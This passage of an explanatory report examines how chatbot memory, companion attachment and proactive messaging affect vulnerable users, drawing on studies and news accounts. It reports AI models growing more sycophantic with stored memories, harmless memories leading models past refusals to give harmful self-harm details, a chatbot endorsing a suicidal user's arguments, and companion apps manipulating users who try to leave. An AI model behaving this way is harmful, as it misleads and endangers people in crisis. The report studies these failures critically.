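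The low figures for science and medicine are somewhat reassuring, but they come from multiple-choice exam questions, and weaker models do worse on facts. Xiang and colleagues preceded factual questions with natural-sounding but wrong memories, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With these memories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. A vulnerable user on a free or cheap product may well be talking to a model of this class.

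Part of the effect may also come from how the software introduces the stored information. Bensal and colleagues gave models the same transcript under two prompts. On moral questions, sycophancy was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the transcript as memories.

### What a note or summary leaves out

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to the step in which software writes the notes. A system that takes its notes mainly from the user's messages can keep a misconception and lose the reply that corrected it. The clearest example is Mem0, whose sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the invented assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had argued against it. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user had also accepted the correction. A person in despair may be among the least likely to write "you're right, I was wrong", and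 the notes would then record their despair but not the assistant's reply to it.

One person's account of a suicidal crisis, posted on an online forum, describes something similar. The writer kept no transcripts, so nobody can check it. In July 2025, the writer was arguing with a chatbot about whether to go on living. For several days, by this account, the chatbot pointed out flaws in the writer's reasoning and suggested finding a therapist. When the conversation reached its length limit, the writer had the chatbot summarise it and used the summaries to continue in a new conversation. The chatbot then focused on the writer's own arguments for dying and began to endorse them. The writer eventually backed out, partly because the choice had come to feel like the chatbot's.

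The writer's explanation is that the summaries kept the logic of the earlier exchange but lost its nuances. This is plausible because an argument for dying fits into a few lines, while the objections to it and the writer's own doubts were spread over days of messages. But the writer had asked for these summaries, so the case doesn't involve an automatic memory feature. A chatbot's answers can also vary between conversations for other reasons, and without the transcripts there is no way to tell whether the summaries caused the difference.

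When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of what each side had said, sycophancy on the moral questions dropped from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. In a related experiment, longer summaries were not consistently better than shorter ones, so what a summary includes seems to matter more than its length. For someone in crisis, the summary should include the chatbot's replies.

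The team also tried passing the assistant's replies to Mem0 as though the user had written them. This halved sycophancy, to 20.3%, but in the resulting notes the user appeared to hold both the misconception and the correction. Bensal and colleagues do not recommend either fix as it stands. Their summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and the researchers expect the results to get worse as a person's history grows. The experiments also used only one short invented conversation per question, while some delusions develop over weeks.

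### When a history makes a dangerous request look reasonable

The experiments described so far concern questions that a chatbot should answer, but memory can also affect whether it refuses a request. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which harmless and truthful memories lead a model to assume an innocent reason for a harmful request. In their example, a chatbot with memories of a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

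The researchers took harmful questions in eight categories, including self-harm, from existing safety tests. Five models answered them first with no memory and then with each of five memory systems, which held the everyday histories of ten invented people. When a memory system was in use, the model received three memories per question. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request and supplied details someone could act on. The table gives the range across the five memory systems.

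| Model | All categories, no memory | All categories, with memory | Self-harm, no memory | Self-harm, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16% | 16.6–21.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 4% | 10.1–19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 2% | 5.8–12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 1% | 20.4–39.8% |

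Overall, memory increased the rate of harmful answers by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. The most alarming result was for DeepSeek-V3.2 on self-harm questions. It was almost always safe when it knew nothing about the user, but gave harmful answers to between a fifth and two-fifths of the same questions once it had a few facts about the person.

Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on one of five themes (irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness) to the histories, and tested GPT-4o with one of the memory systems. Harmful answers rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme. If conversations about depression also lead to more harmful answers about self-harm, that is the opposite of what a clinician would want, because a history of depression should make a model more careful with questions about self-harm.

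Guo and colleagues also rewrote the harmful questions to sound like something each invented person would ask, producing 1,986 new questions. Without memory, Qwen3-235B did about as well on these as on the originals. With memory, it did much worse, especially for Deborah, a persona who had lost family and friends and relied heavily on the chatbot for emotional support. Its performance declined least for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routine. The researchers conclude that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk, but they tested only ten personas, so something else in Deborah's history could explain her result.

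The models in this study are now old, and the test asked each harmful question without the conversation that would normally surround it. As a simple countermeasure, the system looked for memories that might seem to excuse the request and, before answering, added a reminder not to use them that way. On GPT-4o mini, this cut harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. Two of the systems remained about as good at using memories for ordinary questions, but the third became clearly worse.

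### When a memory carries a warning

A stored note can also protect someone. If the model receives the note about the woman's medication along with her June message about sleeping little and having many ideas, it has reason to treat the message as a possible sign of mania rather than good news.

Stored information pulls a model's answers towards whatever it contains, and there is some general evidence that accurate notes help. When the invented user in Bensal and colleagues' test held a correct belief, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer on 38% to 43% of science and medical questions and 72% to 87% of moral ones.

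OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A model trained for safety work writes them. OpenAI keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, stores them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. ChatGPT can then respond more carefully to a request that looks innocent by itself because of what the person said in an earlier conversation.

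OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant internally on simulated high-risk situations spread over several conversations. The rate of safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. This is the most direct test of whether a warning can carry over, and the result is encouraging. But OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers that used the summaries and those that did not. OpenAI reports no separate result for people who had recovered from a crisis, who are most likely to be treated with unnecessary caution.

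A model may also fail to respond to a warning sign that is already in the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) examined this within single conversations. The model it tested had an estimated 85% chance of acknowledging risk in its first reply when the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only a 27% chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The model was more likely to acknowledge risk as the user disclosed more risks. This is a reason to carry information over between conversations, since several weak signs from different days might together prompt a response that no single sign would.

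Outside testers have found signs that ChatGPT draws on a person's history. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. The parent accounts received no alerts, which came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. It could not see OpenAI's rules, and the alerts may work quite differently from the safety summaries. If the inference is right, a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time on a new account might not trigger an alert.

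Giving too much weight to the past also causes problems. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a paper on the safety of mental-health chatbots, includes instructions for reviewing conversations. Under these instructions, reviewers should not flag someone solely because they were suicidal in an earlier session. Reviewers can use an earlier crisis to understand a remark such as "still feeling this way", but something in the current session has to justify the flag. This protects a person who has recovered and only wants help with a cover letter, but reviewers may miss someone who is suicidal again and hides it well.

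## Attachment, dependence and loss in long relationships with a bot

Stored notes affect how a person feels about a bot as well as what the bot writes. Over months, some users come to see it as a companion with whom they share a past. This companionship can be a comfort, though some people find it hard to give up. They can also lose the companion if the company that runs it changes it or shuts it down.

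### Why separate replies feel like one companion

A companion bot's replies seem to come from one character because the software gives the model the same name, personality and notes every time. Suppose a boy mentions in October that his father has moved out and is staying with an uncle, and in November the bot asks whether his father is still there. The boy may feel that someone has been thinking about him, although the bot is only using a stored note.

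In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) divide the experience of a relationship with a companion bot into three parts. The bot responds at any hour to what the user has just written. Its memory gives the two of them a shared past. Its stable name, manner and apparent preferences make it seem that somebody is there. Companion bots combine all three, whereas a character in a novel has a personality but can't answer a reader, and early chatbots could answer but normally kept no long history.

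People can know that a chatbot is a program and still feel that it has a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. One user in Namvarpour's study knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

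This account is plausible, but it comes from what users wrote, not from an experiment. None of the studies described below compared a bot with memory to the same bot without it, so they can't show how much of the attachment is due to memory.

### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond with the bot. Heavy use means spending a lot of time with it or sending it many messages. Emotional dependence is reliance on a bot for comfort that the person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support. A programmer may use a chatbot all day without becoming attached to it. A widower may be fond of a bot he talks to for ten minutes each evening and still see his daughter every Sunday.

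OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured these separately in two linked papers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Seeing the bot as a friend | Agreement with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" |
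| Heavy use | Time or number of messages | Minutes a day, or messages in a day |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | A questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the bot and a feeling of needing it | A nine-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 |

The dependence questionnaire doesn't measure whether the bot has displaced other people, which is part of the definition above. The researchers measured that with a separate questionnaire on contact with family and friends. They also used software to label conversations for signs such as seeking support or using pet names. These labels describe only the text, and a lonely-sounding message may come from someone who is just having a bad evening.

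### What teenagers describe on Reddit

Namvarpour and colleagues studied how young people describe these relationships. They collected 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and filtered them by keyword. A language model then picked out posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written, using clues such as mentions of exams or parents, but nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

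The model also extracted quotations, and the team kept the 17,053 that matched the original post exactly. These came from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Clustering software sorted the quotations into topics but could not place 38%. Two of the researchers reviewed the topics together, kept 53 and arranged them in seven groups. They did not code the material independently, so there is no measure of how far two readers would agree.

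Users in these accounts described several benefits. Some turned to a bot to avoid waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission. One found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a bot than with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to confess their feelings to a crush. Some used a fictional scene to describe panic or painful events that were too hard to talk about directly.

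The same features also caused problems. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to talk to a bot almost every day. Another did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A third wrote that the bot gave them most of what they wanted and that real people now had a harder time meeting their expectations. Some users had trouble remembering whether an event had happened in their life or in a chat. Bots could also turn a parental or comforting role sexual. In one account, this happened even after the user had said they were underage.

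None of this shows how common the problems are. The keyword filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social difficulty, and the instructions for choosing quotations favored those about dependence and trouble stopping. A teenager who happily uses a companion bot for twenty minutes a day has little reason to post about it, and the filter might have dropped such a post.

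In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about chatbot addiction and the other about the dangers of AI. The main theme was dependency and displaced relationships in 176 posts, and relapse, recovery and support in 153. People who write about relapse have usually tried to cut down and failed, which is a better sign of dependence than long hours alone. But people who join a community on chatbot addiction have already decided that their use is a problem.

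### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found

Phang and colleagues used software to label emotional signs in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They concentrated on people who were among the top 1,000 users of its voice mode on at least one day in late 2024. Among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed any given emotional sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

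Over three months, emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, although they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the bot or something else in those users' lives caused the increase. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did. A limit based only on hours of use would therefore restrict many people who have no emotional tie to the bot and miss others who do.

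The second paper reports a trial in which participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral, professional voice or a warmer voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Their average age was 40, and most had never used a companion bot.

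The table gives differences between groups after adjusting for starting scores, age, sex and time spent. The last column shows how scores varied with daily use.

| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Warm voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
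| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between groups are small. The largest, 0.11 points on the dependence scale, is about 15% of the standard deviation at the first measurement, and it goes against the common assumption that a warmer, more human-sounding bot must create more dependence. Among people who began with high dependence scores, those who used the warm voice ended with lower scores than those who used text. But the advantages of voice faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

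These comparisons are flawed because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which removed any effect the voice had by making people talk longer. Participants with the warm voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. If the warm voice led to more use, and more use to more dependence, the adjustment would make the voice look safer than it was.

Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. This is the study's most quoted result, but the researchers did not assign anyone to talk longer. A participant who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and then used ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causation.

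Researchers first measured dependence a week into the trial, so the results don't include any rise in the first few days. Every group also had ChatGPT's memory turned on, so the trial can't show whether a bot's memory increases users' dependence on it.

The trial was also short, and its participants were light users who averaged about 5 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying how attachment develops over longer periods, including on general-purpose chatbots. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that the team reads court documents from cases of alleged harm to see how the exchanges changed, and simulates long conversations between chatbots and artificial users with different characteristics. The team hopes to find the right moment to intervene, perhaps by warning the user or changing how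 the chatbot responds.

The university announced the research programme on 17 November 2026 and gave no results. Both methods have limits. Court documents contain one side's allegations and leave out people who talked to a bot in the same way without coming to harm. An artificial user can show how a chatbot responds to growing attachment, but not whether a real person would have become attached.

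### Do companions cause loneliness or relieve it?

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so young people with friends use AI companions too. In most countries, users more often rated their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

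The link with loneliness could arise in several ways. A bot might take up evenings that a teenager would have spent with friends. A teenager who is already lonely might turn to a bot, which fits a finding in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that children use chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. Or something else, such as a move to a new town, might cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The survey's researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

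Surveys could link companion bots to loneliness even if the bots helped. Suppose lonely teenagers score 8 out of 10 for loneliness, a companion bot lowers this to 7, and teenagers who never use one score 4. A survey taken afterwards would find that users are lonelier than non-users, although the bot had made every user less lonely. To learn whether a bot makes people more or less lonely, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they start using it and compare them with similar people who don't get one.

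The trial by Fang and colleagues followed people for four weeks but had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly, with a reported coefficient of −0.02 on a four-point scale, and participants also socialised less with other people. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. More than half of the people recruited did not finish, and those who disliked the experience may have been more likely to leave.

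Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people felt less lonely after using chatbots even briefly. Together with the accounts on Reddit, this makes short-term relief believable. The trial's own evidence of relief is weak and comes from adults with moderate loneliness who talked to a bot for a few minutes a day for a month. It can't be extended to an isolated 15-year-old who talks to one every night for a year. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations led participants who already socialised little to socialise slightly less, which is a warning for isolated people.

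Relief may also matter most during a particular period of someone's life. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press about moving to the Chinese city of Chengdu for a first job and knowing nobody of the same age. Song wanted someone experienced and tolerant to talk to, "and AI did the work". In the interview, published in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), Song also described not being very attached to AI. This is a single account of someone who got help from a bot without coming to depend on it.

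### When the companion forgets, changes or disappears

A user can lose a companion while the account still exists. The character depends on the stored notes, the instructions that set its personality and the model that writes its replies. If the notes are lost, the character no longer remembers what was in them. If the operator replaces the model, a character with the same name and memories may write differently. If the service closes, the user loses all of these at once.

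Forgetting is the most common of these losses, because memory systems easily drop details. One user in the Reddit study kept reminding a character of things that it then forgot again. Changes in style could also hurt. Another user wanted the old character back, with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation, and a third felt after an update that the character had died. Temporary failures could frighten people who relied on the bot to stay calm, and one user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down.

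Some users tried to protect themselves by copying old conversations into another account, and one built a replacement for the platform. Others kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. A copy of the chats preserves the shared past, but not the model that gave the character its way of talking. This is probably why one user did not expect a character recreated on another service to feel like the same companion. Companies also have considerable power over attached users as a result, because those users can't easily take their companion elsewhere if the price rises.

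In an early large-scale example, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, and many users complained that a partner they had known for months had suddenly turned cold. The following month Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February. Something similar happened with a general-purpose chatbot in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and initially removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Namvarpour and colleagues recount that many users had become attached to GPT-4o's personality and protested, and that OpenAI then brought the model back for paying users.

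The most sweeping recent case was in China, where rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended their companion features that day. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Qwen's characters disappeared immediately. Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them on 15 October. The two apps don't share servers, and users doubted their characters would be the same after the move.

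Li Linlin, aged 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old postgraduate also surnamed Li, possibly the same woman, whose companion was based on a video game character. Soon after she started using it, she was talking to it for more than five hours a day, over ten times the daily average of the heaviest user in Fang's trial. She credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She accepted that the company had business and legal reasons for the shutdown, but objected to how abrupt it was and felt it had ended a relationship.

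Another user, surnamed Chen, had built a copy of an ex-boyfriend from recordings of his voice and details of his personality, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. At first it let her say things she had never been able to tell him. Then the chatting became an addiction that made her cling to the past, and she began to value the bot more than her memories of the real relationship. She still grieved when it closed. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new copy on another platform, but neither felt the same.

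These two accounts show why grief is a poor test of dependence. Li and Chen were both distressed after the shutdown, so a questionnaire that measures distress at separation would probably have given both women high scores. But Li said her companion had helped her, while Chen said hers had kept her from moving on. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to know how the women had been sleeping, working and seeing other people before the shutdown.

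Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that users want to preserve a sense of being remembered, and that society does not recognise their grief. Chen wants platforms to help people save memories, move characters and mourn instead of cutting them off. Teenagers can also lose access when a platform introduces an age limit. One user in the Reddit study had relied on an app to manage their mental health, then lost access because they were a minor.

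Reporters tend to look for people who are upset, so these interviews don't show how many users grieved or for how long. The shutdown may have helped some people, perhaps even Chen, rebuild relationships that the bot had displaced. But when an operator removes a companion overnight, the users who depend on it most are likely to be hurt most, and they lose their usual source of comfort at the same time.

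## How a bot decides to write first

A chatbot may still message a user who has started to use it less. The operator's rules determine when it writes and to whom, and even a rule that seems considerate can send more messages to the people who find the bot hardest to leave.

### From a timer to a message

Suppose the woman who stopped her medication in March wrote to her chatbot about a job interview on a Sunday and has not written since. On Wednesday evening, a timer triggers a program that goes through the operator's user accounts. An event such as an incoming email can also trigger it.

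The program then checks whether she is eligible for a message. The rule might require that she has written recently, has not switched these messages off and has not already had one this week. Software can check all this without reading what she wrote. The check is therefore predictable and takes little computing, but it treats forty messages about a holiday the same as forty about wanting to die.

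Next, the software picks a subject from memory. The interview is an obvious choice, though any note may be out of date. OpenAI warned that Pulse, ChatGPT's feature for daily updates, might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. It also said that Pulse could use a linked calendar to remind someone to buy a birthday gift. A widower whose calendar still lists his wife's birthday could get that reminder. Pulse checks its topics for harmful content, but a gift suggestion would presumably pass.

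The model now writes the message, using the note and the operator's instructions on tone. It might produce "How did the interview go?"

If she answers, an ordinary conversation begins, which produces new notes and may keep her eligible for another message. If she doesn't, the software may stop messaging her or wait longer before trying again. Responses can also shape later messages. Pulse uses a thumbs up or down to choose the next day's topics, and Muse keeps notes on which nudges work.

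### Reminders, updates, check-ins and re-engagement

Unprompted messages have different purposes, and an operator should judge each kind by a different result.

| Kind of message | Example | Who wanted it | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested reminder | "Time for your evening tablet" | The user, who set the time and subject | The user takes the tablet |
| Task update | "Your train is cancelled" | The user, who set the task but not the moment | The user finds out in time to act |
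| Wellbeing check-in | "Yesterday sounded hard. How are you today?" | The user or the operator | The person is safer or gets help, whether or not they reply |
| Re-engagement message | "I thought of a new ending for our story" | The operator | The user comes back to the product |

A message the user asked for can later seem unprompted. For example, someone with dementia may forget setting a reminder.

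Check-ins and re-engagement messages are the hardest to tell apart because the same words can serve both purposes. Knowing what the operator measures helps. If it counts replies and keeps the wordings that get the most, its check-ins will gradually turn into re-engagement messages, even if nobody intended that. A "How are you today?" that made someone feel a little better would count as a failure if they went for a walk instead of replying.

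OpenAI has written that less time in ChatGPT is often "a sign it worked", which is the right standard for a reminder or an update. It designed Pulse to end after a limited set of cards so that users don't keep scrolling. But each card disappears at the end of the day unless the user saves it or asks a follow-up question, which puts some pressure on people to open the app daily.

### Meta's Project Omni

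One of the more specific eligibility rules to become public came from Meta. In mid-2025 Business Insider reported on training documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling company working with Meta. The documents were for Project Omni, an effort to teach chatbots to send follow-up messages. These chatbots were custom characters that people could build in Meta's AI Studio without programming. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the documents promised value for users and said the project aimed to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

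The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* reports that Meta's bots could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. A bot could send one follow-up and had to stop if the user ignored it. In one sample message, a film-themed bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has found any new soundtracks and offers ideas for the next movie night. Freelance workers simulated such messages and checked that they were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

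These limits would prevent the worst nuisance, since a person who never answered would get only one message. But anyone can send five messages in a couple of minutes, so the activity threshold mainly excludes people who have barely tried the bot or have stopped using it.

The bots also had to avoid emotional or controversial subjects unless the user had raised them. This exception is sensible during a conversation, because a bot that refused to discuss a user's grief would seem cold. It works less well for a message sent days later. Read literally, the rule protects users from a sudden question about self-harm only if they have never confided in the bot about it.

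The aim stated in the training documents is much better evidence of Meta's motive than its forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, which several reports connected to the project. The forecast is weak evidence because most of those sales were to come from agreements with companies that use Meta's Llama models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025).

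Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature but declined to tell Business Insider which parts were already public, so the 2025 reports describe a test. SiliconANGLE reported that Character.AI and Replika had already experimented with bots that messaged users first. Meta's newer agent, Muse, also writes first, but Omni's limits may not apply to it.

### What leads a dot to write

Omni's rule depended on how many messages a user had sent, while OpenAI's Dots, the agents inside ChatGPT, depend far more on what is in a user's accounts. A dot starts with information from ChatGPT's memory and keeps working on the user's goals between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the dot "looks for ways to help in the background" when the user isn't working with it. To do this, the dot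 reads the connected apps with tools that cannot change anything in them, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026).

The trigger may therefore be a scheduled check or something the dot finds in an account, such as a clash between two shifts at an event the user is organising. Reynar relays OpenAI's example of an early tester who forgot to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

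Whether a finding deserves a message is harder to decide by counting. The model probably makes much of that judgement itself, based on its memory and the user's goals and past feedback. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes how a dot continuously learns from feedback and picks up a person's preferences and way of thinking. It also lists text messages among the ways to reach a dot, so a dot's replies may appear alongside messages from friends.

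Users choose what a dot may do by itself and can pause it at any time. Individual subscribers must be at least 18. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

These controls are well suited to preventing an unwanted purchase or email, but they do less to prevent messages that harm users by encouraging them. OpenAI suggests that a dot could build a website for a side business, make a launch video and then keep looking for customers. If someone in a manic episode sets that goal at four in the morning, the dot could report new leads all week. Each report would be accurate, polite and part of a task the user asked for. The user might otherwise have dropped the plan after a night's sleep, but the updates keep reminding them of it.

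### How a stopping rule can concentrate contact on dependent users

A rule like Omni's also changes who receives the messages. Imagine a companion bot with 10,000 users, 500 of whom (5%) are emotionally dependent on it. Suppose the activity rule makes 80% of the dependent users eligible for messages, because they write often, but only 20% of the others. The bot sends each eligible user one message and keeps messaging only those who reply. Among the users it messages, 70% of the dependent ones and 20% of the others reply.

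| | Dependent users | Other users | Total | Share dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Eligible for a message | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 17% |
| Still in contact after one message | 280 | 380 | 660 | 42% |

The operator has not looked for dependent people at any point. Their share rises because they are four times as likely as others to be eligible and, once eligible, three and a half times as likely to reply. In terms of odds, meaning the number of dependent users for each other user, the calculation is

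(500 / 9,500) × (80 / 20) × (70 / 20) = 14 / 19

So 280 of the 660 users, or 42%, are dependent. If the bot wrote to all 660 again and the reply rates stayed the same, 196 dependent users and 76 others would reply, raising the dependent share to 72%. The share would probably rise more slowly in practice, because people who have replied once are more likely than average to reply again.

The stopping rule doesn't increase the number of messages dependent people get, since a bot with no limits would keep writing to all 500 of them. But the rule gives people less protection the harder they find it to ignore the bot. It can also mislead the operator. If the operator surveyed the 660 people still in contact, they would find many who are very fond of the bot and might conclude that its messages are popular.

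The size of the effect depends on invented numbers. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to be more dependent, which suggests that an activity rule would favour dependent users. But Phang and colleagues found few emotional signs among most heavy users of voice mode, so a factor of four may be too high. If dependent users were no more likely than others to be eligible or to reply, their share would stay at 5%. An operator could measure the effect by giving a sample of users a dependence questionnaire before turning the messages on, then checking who was still in contact a month later.

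### Why a reply doesn't always mean the user wants to talk

A stopping rule treats a reply as permission to continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that a reply means permission. It examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The study doesn't test first contact, because the user is already in a conversation, but it does show why people write back.

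They first audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each response was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. They found manipulation in 59% of responses on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, had none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

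The audit shows how often these responses occurred, but not whether the companies planned them. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a clingy response there may come from how someone wrote the character. De Freitas and colleagues attribute Flourish's result to its focus on wellbeing, which is plausible but based on a single app.

In an experiment to test the effect on people, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prewritten goodbye and received one of six responses at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

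| Response to the goodbye | Words used | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint of something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Refusal to let go | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
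| Surprise at an early exit | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative responses kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, makes the effect sound larger than it was because people in the neutral group wrote almost nothing after saying goodbye. The largest gain in time was 82 seconds.

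The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative response. In about 75% of these, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were being polite. One participant kept reassuring the bot while trying to leave. Software that measured interest only by replies would have recorded all 250 people as interested.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages for all five responses, and enjoyment explained none of it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

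In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating on a 100-point scale was 46 for a neutral response, 74 for the refusal to let go and 43 for the hint. The difference between the hint and the neutral response was not statistically significant. A company responding to complaints and cancellations might therefore remove its most possessive responses, but it would have little reason to remove the hint, which kept people longest.

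An unprompted message could use the same hint, for example "There's something I've been meaning to tell you". It may work less well on someone who is busy and can leave the notification unread, though it might work better on someone who has been attached to the bot for a year. Guilt had no detectable effect in these experiments, but the participants had met the bot minutes earlier, and the researchers suggest that guilt may need a closer bond. The researchers did not select participants for being lonely, young or unwell.

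### Brief messages after a suicidal crisis

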